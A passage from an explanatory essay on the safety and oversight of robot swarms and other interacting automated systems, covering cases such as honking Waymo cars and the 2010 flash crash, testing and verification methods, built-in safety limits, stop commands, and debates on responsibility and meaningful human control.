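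The voters also expelled many honest robots in some experiments, and the tests with real robots consisted of one run per setting. A waiting period doesn't stop a patient attacker either. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) describes simulations in which groups of three or more "smart" bad robots collected more tokens than the honest ones by appearing useful. Once they held most of the tokens, they could have changed their behaviour and manipulated what the swarm was learning.

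The most reassuring results come from Pacheco and colleagues, whose 12 robots used cameras to agree on the colour of a landmark. The robots decided only after receiving reports backed by two thirds of the tokens at stake. In 200 trials with real robots and up to four attackers, the swarm never agreed on a wrong answer. In 400 longer simulations, all with four attackers, the attackers took control in five. The two results are compatible, because only 40 of the real trials had four attackers, and at a failure rate of 5 in 400 there is a 60% chance that all 40 would succeed.

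Some attackers also lined up in front of the landmark so that the other robots couldn't reach it, and checking messages doesn't prevent this. The first agreement in the simulations took six minutes on average, because the robots had to drive to the landmark before they could report. Drones would be quicker, but any defence that waits for many independent observations takes time, and swarms are usually left unsupervised because time is short.

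### When every unit works correctly

In the summer of 2024, empty Waymo cars waiting between trips in a San Francisco car park began honking at each other and waking people who lived next to it. One resident told the Los Angeles Times that the honking had gone on for two weeks, at all hours (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024).

The cars were honking as programmed. Waymo had recently set them to honk if another vehicle came too close while reversing towards them, which helps to prevent low-speed collisions. Vehicles seldom reverse that close to each other on a street, but dozens of manoeuvres in the car park brought the cars close together, and heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes the result as chain reactions. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted by GM Authority (2024), said the feature had worked well on the streets, but that the company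 "didn't quite anticipate" how often the cars would set it off where they parked. Waymo changed the software.

The fleet was not strictly a swarm, but the honking came from a local rule that each car applied to its neighbours, so testing one car alone would not have revealed the honking. The number of possible encounters also grows faster than the number of cars. Two cars form one pair, and 30 cars form 435.

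Vega and Nowzari describe a common view of emergence, that the only way to learn what a group will do is to "press play and find out" in a simulation. Simulation is worthwhile, but it reveals only what happens in the situations someone chose to simulate. A thousand simulated cars on city streets might never have honked much, while ten in a simulated car park would have revealed the problem. Neighbours noticed the honking in San Francisco, but nobody would be nearby to notice a similar fault in a swarm working out of human sight.

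### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems can also drive one another's behavior even when they have different owners and nobody designed them to work together. The best-documented case was in the US financial markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official inquiry into it by two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini's value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

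High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, were among the first buyers, and then began trading the contracts with each other. According to the official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended with only about 200 more than they had started with.

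The selling program could not distinguish this churn from real demand. At 9%, it would have sold another 2,430 contracts in response to those 27,000 trades alone, 12 times as many as the traders had absorbed. More selling gave the traders more contracts to trade among themselves, which raised the volume again.

By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's computers then automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. In the three minutes after trading resumed, the index price rose by more than 40 points from 1,056.75, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. The damage had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, many of them for ordinary customers.

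Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders bought and sold in much the same pattern when prices fell as they had on the previous three days. Their programs had never held large positions, and all the short-term traders combined never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. An unusually large order on a day when traders were nervous was therefore enough to cause the crash without any malfunction.

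The selling program's exact role is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues cite one market-data firm that concluded none of the program's orders were for immediate sale, and a later study that found about half were. Even with complete trading records, the regulators took almost five months to publish their findings, on 30 September according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

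### Could opposing swarms escalate in the same way?

In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako warns of accidental escalation, which would resemble this crash. For example, two armies might have drones patrolling either side of a border, with each swarm instructed to answer an approach with 1.2 times as many drones as it detects. If a sensor on one side mistakes a flock of birds for ten drones, that side launches 12. The other side sends 14, and the numbers keep growing. If each response takes 30 seconds, more than 60 drones are in the air after five minutes, though neither army intended to attack.

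The exchange grows if the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1 and dies away if it is less than 1. Neither army can check the product in advance, because each can test its swarm against a copy of itself but not against the enemy's secret software. Traders were in a similar position in 2010, since no firm could test its program against everyone else's.

The comparison with markets is imperfect, and some of the differences make armed conflict harder to stop. Both sides of a trade used the same exchange, which could stop everyone at once, but no neutral body can pause two armies. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades, and low prices attract buyers, which helps a market recover, whereas a destroyed ship gives neither side a reason to calm down.

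On the other hand, a drone has to fly somewhere, can explode only once and soon needs a new battery, while a program can trade the same contract many times a second. A swarm that has launched everything can't escalate further by itself. These physical limits give people minutes to respond that the traders did not have, provided that somebody is watching and can still recall the drones. This advantage is smaller if the swarm uses fast missiles or if jamming has cut the link.

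A clash between drones also does not by itself start a war. In the crash, firms had already authorized their programs to trade, but the swarms in the earlier military examples did not choose when to strike. A government would still have to decide whether to respond to the loss of some drones by attacking people. Leaders might find the loss easy to ignore, but they might also have only the swarm's own data on who fired first, and little time to check it.

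The market comparison therefore supports the worry that two swarms with permission to fire could turn a false alarm into a real fight before anyone understood what had started it. It is much weaker evidence that such a fight would grow into a war without further human decisions.

One side can reduce the risk without the other's agreement. If an army limits its swarm to launching 0.6 drones for each enemy drone it detects, the exchange dies away even if the enemy launches 1.5 for each one it detects, because each round of responses by both sides multiplies the number of drones by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. But an enemy that learns of the limit can work out how many drones it needs to overwhelm the defence.

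## Testing, built-in limits and human intervention

A limit of 0.6 drones for every enemy drone works only if the swarm as a whole keeps to it. Suppose 20 launchers detect the same ten enemy drones and each applies the limit independently. Each launches six drones, as designed, so together they launch 120, or 12 for every enemy drone. A test of one launcher would not reveal the problem, because it arises only when several launchers respond to the same drones.

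Software agents have the same difficulty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that AI agents that each pass safety tests can still fail as a group, often only after problems have had time to spread. It recommends testing all the agents together, set up as they will run in practice, over many rounds of interaction. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that simply giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems.

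Moving software from a simulator to real robots can also change how a swarm behaves, because the timing of messages may differ. *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (2025) describes using a formal method to correct designs whose group behaviour depended on this timing. The corrected designs showed no further instability in several evaluations, despite large differences in timing.

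| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How often the swarm fails in the simulated conditions | The effect of anything missing from the simulation |
| Model checking | Whether a simplified model of the swarm can ever break a given rule | Whether the real swarm behaves like the model |
| Field trials | How the real machines behave in the conditions on the day | Rare failures and untried conditions |

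### Simulation and the 300-trial rule

A simulator can run a whole swarm thousands of times with different starting positions, faults and weather. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

A swarm that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. After 300 failure-free trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

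The rule requires independent trials. Running a simulation 300 times with the same random numbers produces the same result 300 times. The rule also covers only the conditions tested. If a swarm always fails in strong wind and 5% of its missions have strong wind, it may pass 300 calm trials and still fail on one mission in 20.

Designers who adjust a swarm until it passes a set of trials need fresh trials to estimate its failure rate. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, Horaira (2026) simulated drones that arrange themselves into a picture without a central computer, and tested them with random numbers not used in tuning. In the hardest setting, one version succeeded in 98% of 120 runs, but in 92% of another 120 that differed only in their random numbers. A few dozen runs would not have been enough to tell a good design from a mediocre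 one.

### Checking every state of a model

Simulation samples the things a swarm might do. Model checking goes through every state that a simplified model of the swarm can reach and looks for a way to break a given rule. If there is none, the rule always holds in the model. Otherwise, the checker can print the steps that led to the failure.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, applied this method to Alpha, an algorithm meant to keep a moving swarm in radio contact. Each robot normally drives straight ahead. If it loses a neighbour and has too few left, it turns round. When it regains a neighbour, it turns in a random direction.

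Alpha's rules were supposed to leave all the robots connected, but earlier researchers had shown that they might not, and Antuña and colleagues confirmed this. In their example, three robots move on a grid of 5 × 5 cells. One loses contact, and then all three head south for ever, so the lost robot never rejoins the others. Real robots would not hold such exact courses, but their errors could just as easily carry the lost robot farther away as bring it back. The example proves that Alpha's rules do not guarantee a reunion, but it does not show how often robots get lost.

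The number of states grows very quickly with the number of robots. On an 8 × 8 grid, each robot in the model can be in any of 64 cells, face any of four directions and have either of two modes of movement, which makes 512 states. Three robots have 512³, or about 134 million, combinations, and four have about 69 billion.

Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states to check by recording positions and directions relative to one of the robots, since a group heading north is equivalent to the same group heading south. This cut the time needed to check three robots on a 6 × 6 grid from almost ten hours to seven minutes, though a typical swarm has far more than three robots.

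Some methods avoid listing every combination. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) presents a proof based on what each robot can sense and do locally. The proof can show that a swarm will never split or collide and will eventually form the intended pattern. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a method for swarms whose size the designers don't know in advance.

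Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, studied robots that move between a limited number of places arranged in a ring. If the ring can be any size and the robots act at different times, no general procedure can determine, for every algorithm for controlling them, whether it is safe. Such a procedure does exist if all the robots act in step.

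Statistical model checking is a compromise that estimates the probability of a failure from many random runs of a model. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that translates robot software into a model that can be checked this way. Checking time grew in proportion to the size of the model, while the time taken by the comparison method grew exponentially. The result is still an estimate, with the same limits as the 300-trial rule.

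Any proof also depends on the model being realistic. In one version of the model used by Antuña and colleagues, all the robots moved at once, so two neighbouring robots could swap cells, which real robots could do only by passing through each other. The team left that version out of the results, but a less obvious mistake could lead to a valid proof about a swarm that could not exist.

### What field trials add

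The simulator that Phillips and colleagues used for their eight drones assumed a perfect radio network. Outdoors, each drone received on average only about 60% of the messages it should have. The slowest message took just under a second in the first round of flights and 2.8 seconds in the second. In the first round, two drones also had much more variable delays than the others, although all eight had identical hardware and software.

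To test the collision checks, the team had a ground station suddenly order all the drones to the same point at the same altitude, as a faulty controller might. The drones detected all 140 impending collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and braked. By the calculation above, 140 successes without a failure put the failure rate below about 2.1%. But drones in the same flight shared the weather and the radio network, so the attempts were not independent and the real upper limit is higher.

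The drones coped with lost messages because they kept sending new ones. If each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The drones broadcast every half second, so the fifth message left two seconds after the first, well within the four seconds that each drone was checking ahead. This calculation assumes that losses are independent, but a building that blocks one message will probably block the next four as well.

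Testing eight drones also reveals little about how a hundred would perform. Phillips and colleagues calculate that each on-board computer could process messages from almost 4,000 drones, but they expect the radio network to become overloaded with far fewer.

### Limits that apply while the swarm runs

Because no test covers everything, designers also build in limits that the swarm's own software enforces while the swarm is running. Common ones are a boundary, a time limit and a minimum distance between units.

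A boundary has to allow for braking distance. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it starts to brake only when it reaches the edge of the permitted area, it will stop 40 metres outside.

A safety filter checks the actions a unit plans and changes only those that would break a limit. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outside researchers run programs on its small wheeled robots, uses such a filter because it can't rely on every visitor's program. According to *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016), the laboratory first simulates each program and gives it a safety score. The filter then checks the robots' commands about 20 times a second, although users whose programs score highly may switch it off.

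Let *d* be the distance between two robots and *D* the minimum separation. The filter works with the quantity *h* = *d*² − *D*², which is zero when the robots are exactly at the minimum. It requires that:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γ* × *h*

In other words, *h* may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant *γ* determines how late the robots may slow down. For two robots heading straight for each other, the rule becomes:

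closing speed ≤ *γ* × (*d*² − *D*²) / (2 × *d*)

Suppose the minimum separation is 2 metres and *γ* is 1 per second.

| Distance between the robots | Highest permitted closing speed |
|---|---|
| 6 m | 2.67 m/s |
| 4 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.83 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 |

The filter always picks the permitted commands closest to the planned ones. If the robots are 6 metres apart and each plans to drive towards the other at 1 metre per second, their closing speed is 2 metres per second and the filter changes nothing. If each plans to drive at 3 metres per second, the closing speed would be 6, so the filter slows both to 1.33.

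Standing still always satisfies this rule, so the filter always has a safe option. But the rule assumes that a robot can change its speed instantly, which is nearly true of small wheeled robots but not of fast drones. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) develops a version for robots with limited acceleration, including groups that mix agile and cumbersome machines. It reports tests in simulation and on four real robots.

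The limit also has to apply to every pair of units. *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes filters that kept a simulated swarm of 100 units away from an obstacle by controlling the swarm's overall distribution. It notes that limiting the distribution does not guarantee a minimum distance between individual units.

### A filter without a central computer

The Robotarium tracks its robots with an overhead camera and runs users' programs on a central server. Horaira used a filter that each drone can apply by itself. The drone calculates a line halfway between itself and each neighbour, and stays on its own side of the line, at a distance of at least its own radius plus the largest random error in its movement.

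In the simulations, each drone had a radius of 1 unit and, at normal difficulty, a movement error of up to 0.14. If two drones are 3 units apart, each may plan to move up to 1.5 − 1 − 0.14 = 0.36 towards the other, without knowing the other's plan. If both plan to move the full 0.36, their planned positions are 2.28 apart. Movement errors can reduce that distance by at most 0.28, to 2, so at worst the drones touch.

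In one test, drones collided in all 720 runs without the filter and in none with it, but they took 14–23% longer to form the picture when the filter was on. Across all the experiments, drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, mostly in jams where drones were waiting. Random errors can push a drone inside its safety margin, and if others surround it, it may have no permitted position left. The filter then picks the least bad move, and the proof no longer applies.

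A swarm that often forms jams would therefore collide more often than the average of about 1 run in 4,200. The simulated drones also sensed each other's positions perfectly, so real drones would need a wider margin.

Drones that avoid collisions can still get stuck when two meet head-on and each waits indefinitely for the other to move. In Horaira's design, a drone that has been blocked for more than six time steps moves sideways for a while, which usually gets the pair past each other. The filter also checks these sideways moves, so a poor one wastes time but does not normally cause a collision.

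### How long a stop command takes

Suppose an operator notices a problem and presses the stop button after 3 seconds. The swarm relays the command from unit to unit, with ten relays of 0.2 seconds each before it reaches the furthest one. At 20 metres per second, that unit travels:

(3 + 10 × 0.2) × 20 = 100 metres

Braking at the rate used above adds another 40 metres. The unit that receives the command after one relay travels only 64 metres before it starts to brake, so units further back may run into those ahead. One remedy is to send a time at which every unit has to stop. They would then all brake together, if their clocks agree and the command arrives before that time.

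Lost messages lengthen the delay. If each relay has a 60% chance of success and each unit sends the command only once, the command has a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting through all ten relays. If every unit repeats the command every 0.2 seconds until the next one receives it, the ten relays take 3.3 seconds on average, and the furthest unit travels about 127 metres before braking.

A direct radio link avoids the relays. Phillips and colleagues equipped each drone with a second, long-range radio used only for contact with the ground. A stop command contains so little data that even a slow link is good enough, though an enemy can jam the link.

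The 3 seconds also depend on the operator paying attention. Hussein and colleagues warn that people are less likely to notice a failure in automation that has worked reliably until then. A supervisor may well react more slowly to a failure in a swarm that has flown 300 missions without trouble than to one in a new swarm.

### When the link is lost, and why stopping can be dangerous

A unit that stops receiving messages has to determine whether the link has failed or only a few messages have been lost. Suppose a base station sends a signal every second and 40% of the signals are lost at random. If a drone treats five missed signals in a row as a lost link, it will have about 22 false alarms an hour. If it waits for ten, it will have about one every four or five hours, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second will travel 200 metres before it reacts to a real failure.

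The unit then needs a fallback that its designers chose in advance.

| Response | When it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The unit can hover or park safely and has power to spare | It blocks others, or its battery runs out |
| Return to base | The route is clear and short | Many units arrive at the same place at once |
| Land or switch off | The ground below is empty | Water, traffic or people below |
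| Continue the task | Mistakes do little harm | Nobody can correct or cancel it |

Stopping is often a poor fallback. A fixed-wing plane can't hover. The drones in Sydney landed in the harbour, and the driverless cars in San Francisco stopped as designed and blocked traffic. Even a robot that stops on empty ground can hold back its group if it keeps transmitting as though it were working. If a battery that supports a power grid switched off whenever it lost contact with the control room, it might do so just when the grid needed it.

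The fallback should therefore depend on where the unit is and what it is doing. A drone could hold position for 30 seconds in case the link returns, then fly home at an altitude reserved for it, and land early only if its battery is too low. Phillips and colleagues' drones hovered after braking until the ground station sent an all-clear. A swarm without supervision would need its own rule for when to continue.

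The other units also have to respond when one goes silent. Each of Horaira's drones claims the position it intends to fill, and the claim fades like an ant trail unless the drone keeps renewing it. If a drone crashes, its claim disappears without anyone reporting the loss. In the hardest setting, the drones formed the picture in only 5% of runs when claims never expired. An untuned version in which claims expired and drones could bid again succeeded in 89%.

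Choosing the expiry time raises the lost-link problem again. If claims expire too soon, a working drone whose messages get lost may lose its place to another, but if they expire too late, the gap left by a crashed drone stays open longer.

### Ways to steer a running swarm

While the link works, an operator can redirect a swarm as well as stop it. Group commands are the simplest way to do this. Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, let an operator shade an area on a tablet. The robots then divided their time between places in proportion to each place's importance, so if the shaded area had 80% of the total importance, the swarm would aim to spend 80% of its time there.

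The team tested the method on four rovers at a field exercise of the OFFSET programme. Each rover planned its own movements and sent its past and planned positions to the others. A rover that loses contact can keep covering the whole area by itself, although it may repeat work the others have done.

An operator can also change the strength of the swarm's rules. In the Boids example, two units settle at a distance of √(*a*/*c*), so raising the separation strength *a* from 4 to 16 while *c* stays at 1 doubles the distance from 2 to 4. This changes the shape of the whole swarm without ordering any particular unit to move. But the effect on a large group is hard to predict, so operators should preferably use only tested settings.

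An operator can steer a swarm by controlling a few leader units. The other members follow them by their usual rules, just as one drone that never changes its altitude draws the others to that altitude. The operator needs a link only to the leaders, but a faulty or hijacked leader influences the swarm as much as one under the operator's control.

### The shepherding experiment

None of these methods works on a swarm that can't receive orders, such as a flock of birds near an airport. Shepherds solve this problem with a dog, and Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) tested a similar arrangement in virtual reality in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*. Their 24 participants used a simulated helper to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. The animals followed Boids rules and moved away from the helper when it came close.

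Each participant controlled the helper in two ways. In one, they steered it continuously with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for four commands: circle left, circle right, drive the flock forward, and stop. After a command, the helper planned its own path around or behind the flock and adjusted it as the flock moved. With each method, participants did one practice trial and then two scored 90-second trials, one with a tight flock and one with a loose flock. The order of the methods and flocks varied between participants.

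With the commands, participants penned about 20 animals on average, compared with 10 by joystick. They also rated their workload lower, at 9.66 instead of 11.87 on a 21-point scale that averages six ratings, such as mental demand and frustration. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants penned fewer animals when the flock was looser, but this had no significant effect on workload.

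The score doubled partly because the software had every animal's exact position and the location of the pen, and calculated where the helper should stand. Joystick users had to judge all this by eye, so the experiment compared a skilled helper with an unskilled one as well as two ways of giving orders.

Yadav and colleagues also suggest that the commands made performance more robust when the flock was loose. The evidence is weak, because the commands' advantage did not differ significantly between loose and tight flocks.

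Only 14 of the 24 participants preferred the commands, even though the commands worked much better on average. Some of the others liked having control of the helper at all times. When asked about their ideal controls, 14 participants suggested using commands for most of the work and direct steering for problems such as a split flock.

The stop command stopped only the helper. The animals kept moving by their own rules, and those near the helper still moved away from it. An operator who steers a swarm this way has no emergency stop for the swarm itself. The experiment took place on a flat field without obstacles and had no radio delay, so steering real animals or drones would be harder.

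### When it helps to wait

A swarm may perform better if its operator waits before giving a new command, because the units need time to settle after the previous one. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. A robot that works alone, by contrast, usually performs worse the longer its operator ignores it.

In the ring of ten units described earlier, for example, the part of a disagreement that fades most slowly has a time constant of 2.6 seconds. If each order causes new disagreement about the heading and the operator sends one every two seconds, 46% of that part remains when the next order arrives. If the operator waits eight seconds, less than 5% remains.

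In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested the idea with 21 people who each guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square. The swarm had to find 40 coloured targets, and a target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once. Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or tell them to keep a suitable distance apart. Each robot received the heading with a random error, then corrected it by averaging its heading with those of its neighbours every two seconds.

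Every participant did the task with no delay, with a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets found** | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| **Heading commands** | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| **Connectivity** | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

When feedback was delayed, people gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Connectivity here is the second-smallest eigenvalue, which determines how fast the robots agree. Walker and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of neglect benevolence, since operators who waited for feedback gave the robots more time to settle.

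But participants found fewer targets with the delay, so although the experiment showed that waiting helps hold a swarm together, it did not show that waiting improves the overall result. The delay also made the display out of date, which could have hidden any benefit of waiting. A fairer test would give operators up-to-date information and make some of them wait. With the predictive display, the number of targets found did not differ significantly from the number found without delay, though a test with only 21 participants could have missed a small loss.

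*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) later proved that the effect exists in a class of simple mathematical systems and gave a way to calculate the best moment for a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people learned to come close to the best timing, and that displays showing how close the swarm was to agreement could help them.

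It makes sense for an operator to let the swarm settle before changing its direction during a long search, but not before an emergency stop. In an event that lasts ten seconds, the operator may have no time to wait between orders.

### Checks that work when nobody can act

If operators cannot reach the swarm, they cannot stop or steer it, and only limits that the units enforce themselves still apply. The reliability of these limits depends on what information the units need to enforce them.

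A drone needs only a clock to follow a time limit. If it flies at 20 metres per second and must land after ten minutes, it can get at most 12 km from its launch point in still air, even if it has lost all contact and doesn't know its position. A steady wind of 5 metres per second could add 3 km. A geographic boundary is more precise, but the drone has to know its position, and interference with satellite signals can give it a false one. To keep a minimum separation, the drone needs up-to-date information about its neighbours, from sensors or messages.

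Combining limits that depend on different things is safer. If a boundary and a return-to-base rule both use satellite positions, a loss of signal may disable both at once, while a time limit still works. A drone that can also detect when its position has become unreliable could land before the time runs out.

Before launch, people can still test the whole swarm, including with deliberate radio failures, and refuse to launch in conditions that nobody has tested. After the mission, they can compare any logs they recover with the simulator's predictions and correct the simulator.

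Conditions can change after take-off, so the units also need to detect when conditions are outside the tested range. At the Melbourne show, the wind speed appeared on a screen, but neither pilot noticed it. In an unsupervised swarm, the drones themselves would have to compare the wind speed with the tested limit and land before the wind made landing unsafe.

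## Responsibility and the rules on human control

When harm is unintended, courts usually look for a person who could have foreseen and prevented it. That person can be hard to find if an unsupervised swarm miscalculates the effect of the wind and a drone falls on a spectator. The designers wrote rules for individual drones, someone else launched them, and the fall may have resulted from the way several drones reacted to one another.

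### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine has caused harm but no person seems to be a fair target for blame. Andreas Matthias described it in 2004 for machines that learn. Longo shows how it can arise even if everyone tells the truth. The designers built only an early framework, the testers confirmed that the product met its requirements, the managers relied on expert advice, and the operator points out that the system acted by itself.

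The usual reply is that the people behind the machine remain responsible. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Anyone who releases a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict has chosen to take a risk. If they skipped the tests or ignored a warning, they are to blame for what follows, even if they never intended it.

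This reply works well for compensation. A court can order a careless company to pay without proof that it meant harm, and in many countries a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took care. New EU rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product. They also make it easier for injured people to prove their case when the technology is very complex. In war, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever weapons they use.

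Criminal guilt is harder to establish. Commanders can be guilty of war crimes committed by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to act. But a drone can't commit a crime, so this rule may not apply when a swarm causes the harm. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander intended the harm or knowingly took an unacceptable risk. They would probably fail if the swarm had passed thorough tests and the commander had used it as instructed.

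It may be right that nobody is punished in such a case, as after any accident that careful people could not have foreseen. Someone still has to explain what happened, compensate the victims and prevent a repeat. Longo also cites research by Merel Ekelhof showing that no single person controls every step of a military strike, even without autonomous weapons. Swarms add to this existing problem, which organisations can reduce by deciding in advance who is responsible for what.

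### A rescue swarm misses a casualty

Suppose 20 drones search a town after an earthquake. Their software divides the town into 400 squares and proposes to mark a square as clear once two drones have flown over it without detecting anyone. In tests with volunteers lying in the open, one pass found 90% of them. Two independent passes would miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the screen shows "99%" beside each square.

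Two drones each make one pass over a woman lying under a tarpaulin. Each pass has only a 30% chance of finding her, so the chance that both miss her is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and both do. The operator has 20 minutes to approve all 400 squares, or three seconds each, and approves her square along with the rest. The rescuers search elsewhere, and she dies.

No drone broke down, and neither drone's miss alone would have been enough to clear the square. The only human decision about the square in the log is the operator's approval, so an inquiry will probably start there. Longo calls this a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a situation in which the person nearest the system takes the blame for a whole organisation's failures, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

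The operator in this case deserves little of that blame. Longo cites four requirements for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The operator could have rejected the square but had no way of knowing that the 99% did not apply to covered ground. Looking at each square for 30 seconds would have taken more than three hours.

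A different design would change who is at fault. If the software had flagged the 40 squares where rubble or fabric could hide a person, the operator could have checked each one for 30 seconds in the same 20 minutes. An operator who then approved the woman's square without looking at it would deserve much of the blame.

Longo takes four kinds of responsibility gap from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. All four could appear here.

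| Gap | In this case | Who could have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is fairly to blame | The operator lacked time and information, and the engineers may not have thought of tarpaulins | The manufacturer, by testing with hidden volunteers |
| The people involved can't explain the decision | The operator can't say why the square counted as clear | The engineers, by showing what the drones could not see |
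| The public gets no explanation | The family learns only that someone approved the square | The rescue service, by reporting the swarm's blind spots |
| Nobody is in a position to prevent the harm | Checking covered ground was nobody's job | The commander, by assigning that job before launch |

Better logs would help too. Longo wants them to include what the operator could see and the reasons available at the time, as well as the decision. Reviewers could then tell whether an operator was overloaded, broke the rules, or had reasonable doubts about them.

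Removing the operator would not solve the problem. If the swarm cleared squares by itself, the last human decision would be the launch, and the blame might fall on whoever ordered it. That person may have known no more about the tests than the operator did.

### What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular through campaigners against autonomous weapons, especially the British group Article 36, from 2013. Its meaning is disputed, but the most developed version, which Longo adopts, has two conditions:

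- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons and instructions of the people responsible for it.
- **Tracing:** at least one responsible person or institution has to understand what the system can do and what effects it might have, or be in a position to understand this.

The rescue swarm failed the tracking condition because it treated covered ground like open ground. It may also have failed the tracing condition, if nobody had worked out what this would mean for people under cover. Some researchers add a third condition, that operators and the people affected must be able to challenge the system's decisions. In the example, a neighbour who knew the woman was at home would need a way to have her square reopened.

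Longo therefore argues that having a person in the loop is not enough. The operator approved every square but had no real control. Requiring human approval can even make matters worse by encouraging people to approve everything and moving responsibility from the designers to frontline staff.

People can keep control of a swarm without directing every drone. Longo wants people and institutions to control the mission's purpose and boundaries, any classification with moral weight, and the review afterwards. Longo also wants people to be able to intervene while the system runs, but only "where feasible". A swarm that maps flood damage overnight with nobody watching could meet this standard, but one that decides which casualties to rescue first probably could not.

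Swarms make the tracing condition harder to meet, because an engineer who understands each drone may still be unable to predict what the group will do. There is also no agreed way to measure whether control is meaningful or only nominal, a problem Longo lists as open.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reject meaningful human control as a standard for military use. They argue that "control" implies machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them, so the standard holds back forces whose robots can do more. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, based on how many Western armies already treat junior officers.

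Under mission command, a commander gives subordinates a purpose, a desired result and an acceptable level of risk, and lets them decide how to achieve the result. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. Hepworth and colleagues list four functions: setting the intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. For a swarm, the order might be to find vehicles on the north bank by dawn, stay away from the village and accept the loss of up to five drones.

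The criticism does not really apply to Longo, who also leaves individual movements to the machines and has people set the purpose and boundaries. In practice, Longo's proposal and mission command would lead to many of the same orders. They differ more in what they require of the machine. Longo wants evidence that it responds to human reasons and that someone understands its effects, while mission command relies on trust between a commander and subordinates who share an understanding of the problem.

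A swarm probably cannot be a subordinate in this sense. A lieutenant ordered to secure a bridge already knows not to fire on an ambulance, can refuse an unlawful order and can be court-martialled. A swarm has only the constraints that someone thought to include. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty by rating several principles of mission command as applicable to machines in some contexts but not in others.

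If the swarm can't answer for its choices, more of the responsibility stays with the commander. That would be fair if the commander knew well how the swarm interprets orders, but the tracing condition requires the same knowledge. The fourth function, monitoring, also assumes a working link. When jamming cuts the link, the commander can rely only on the instructions the swarm received earlier.

### The US rules on autonomous weapons

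The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the 2023 update left the policy's core unchanged.

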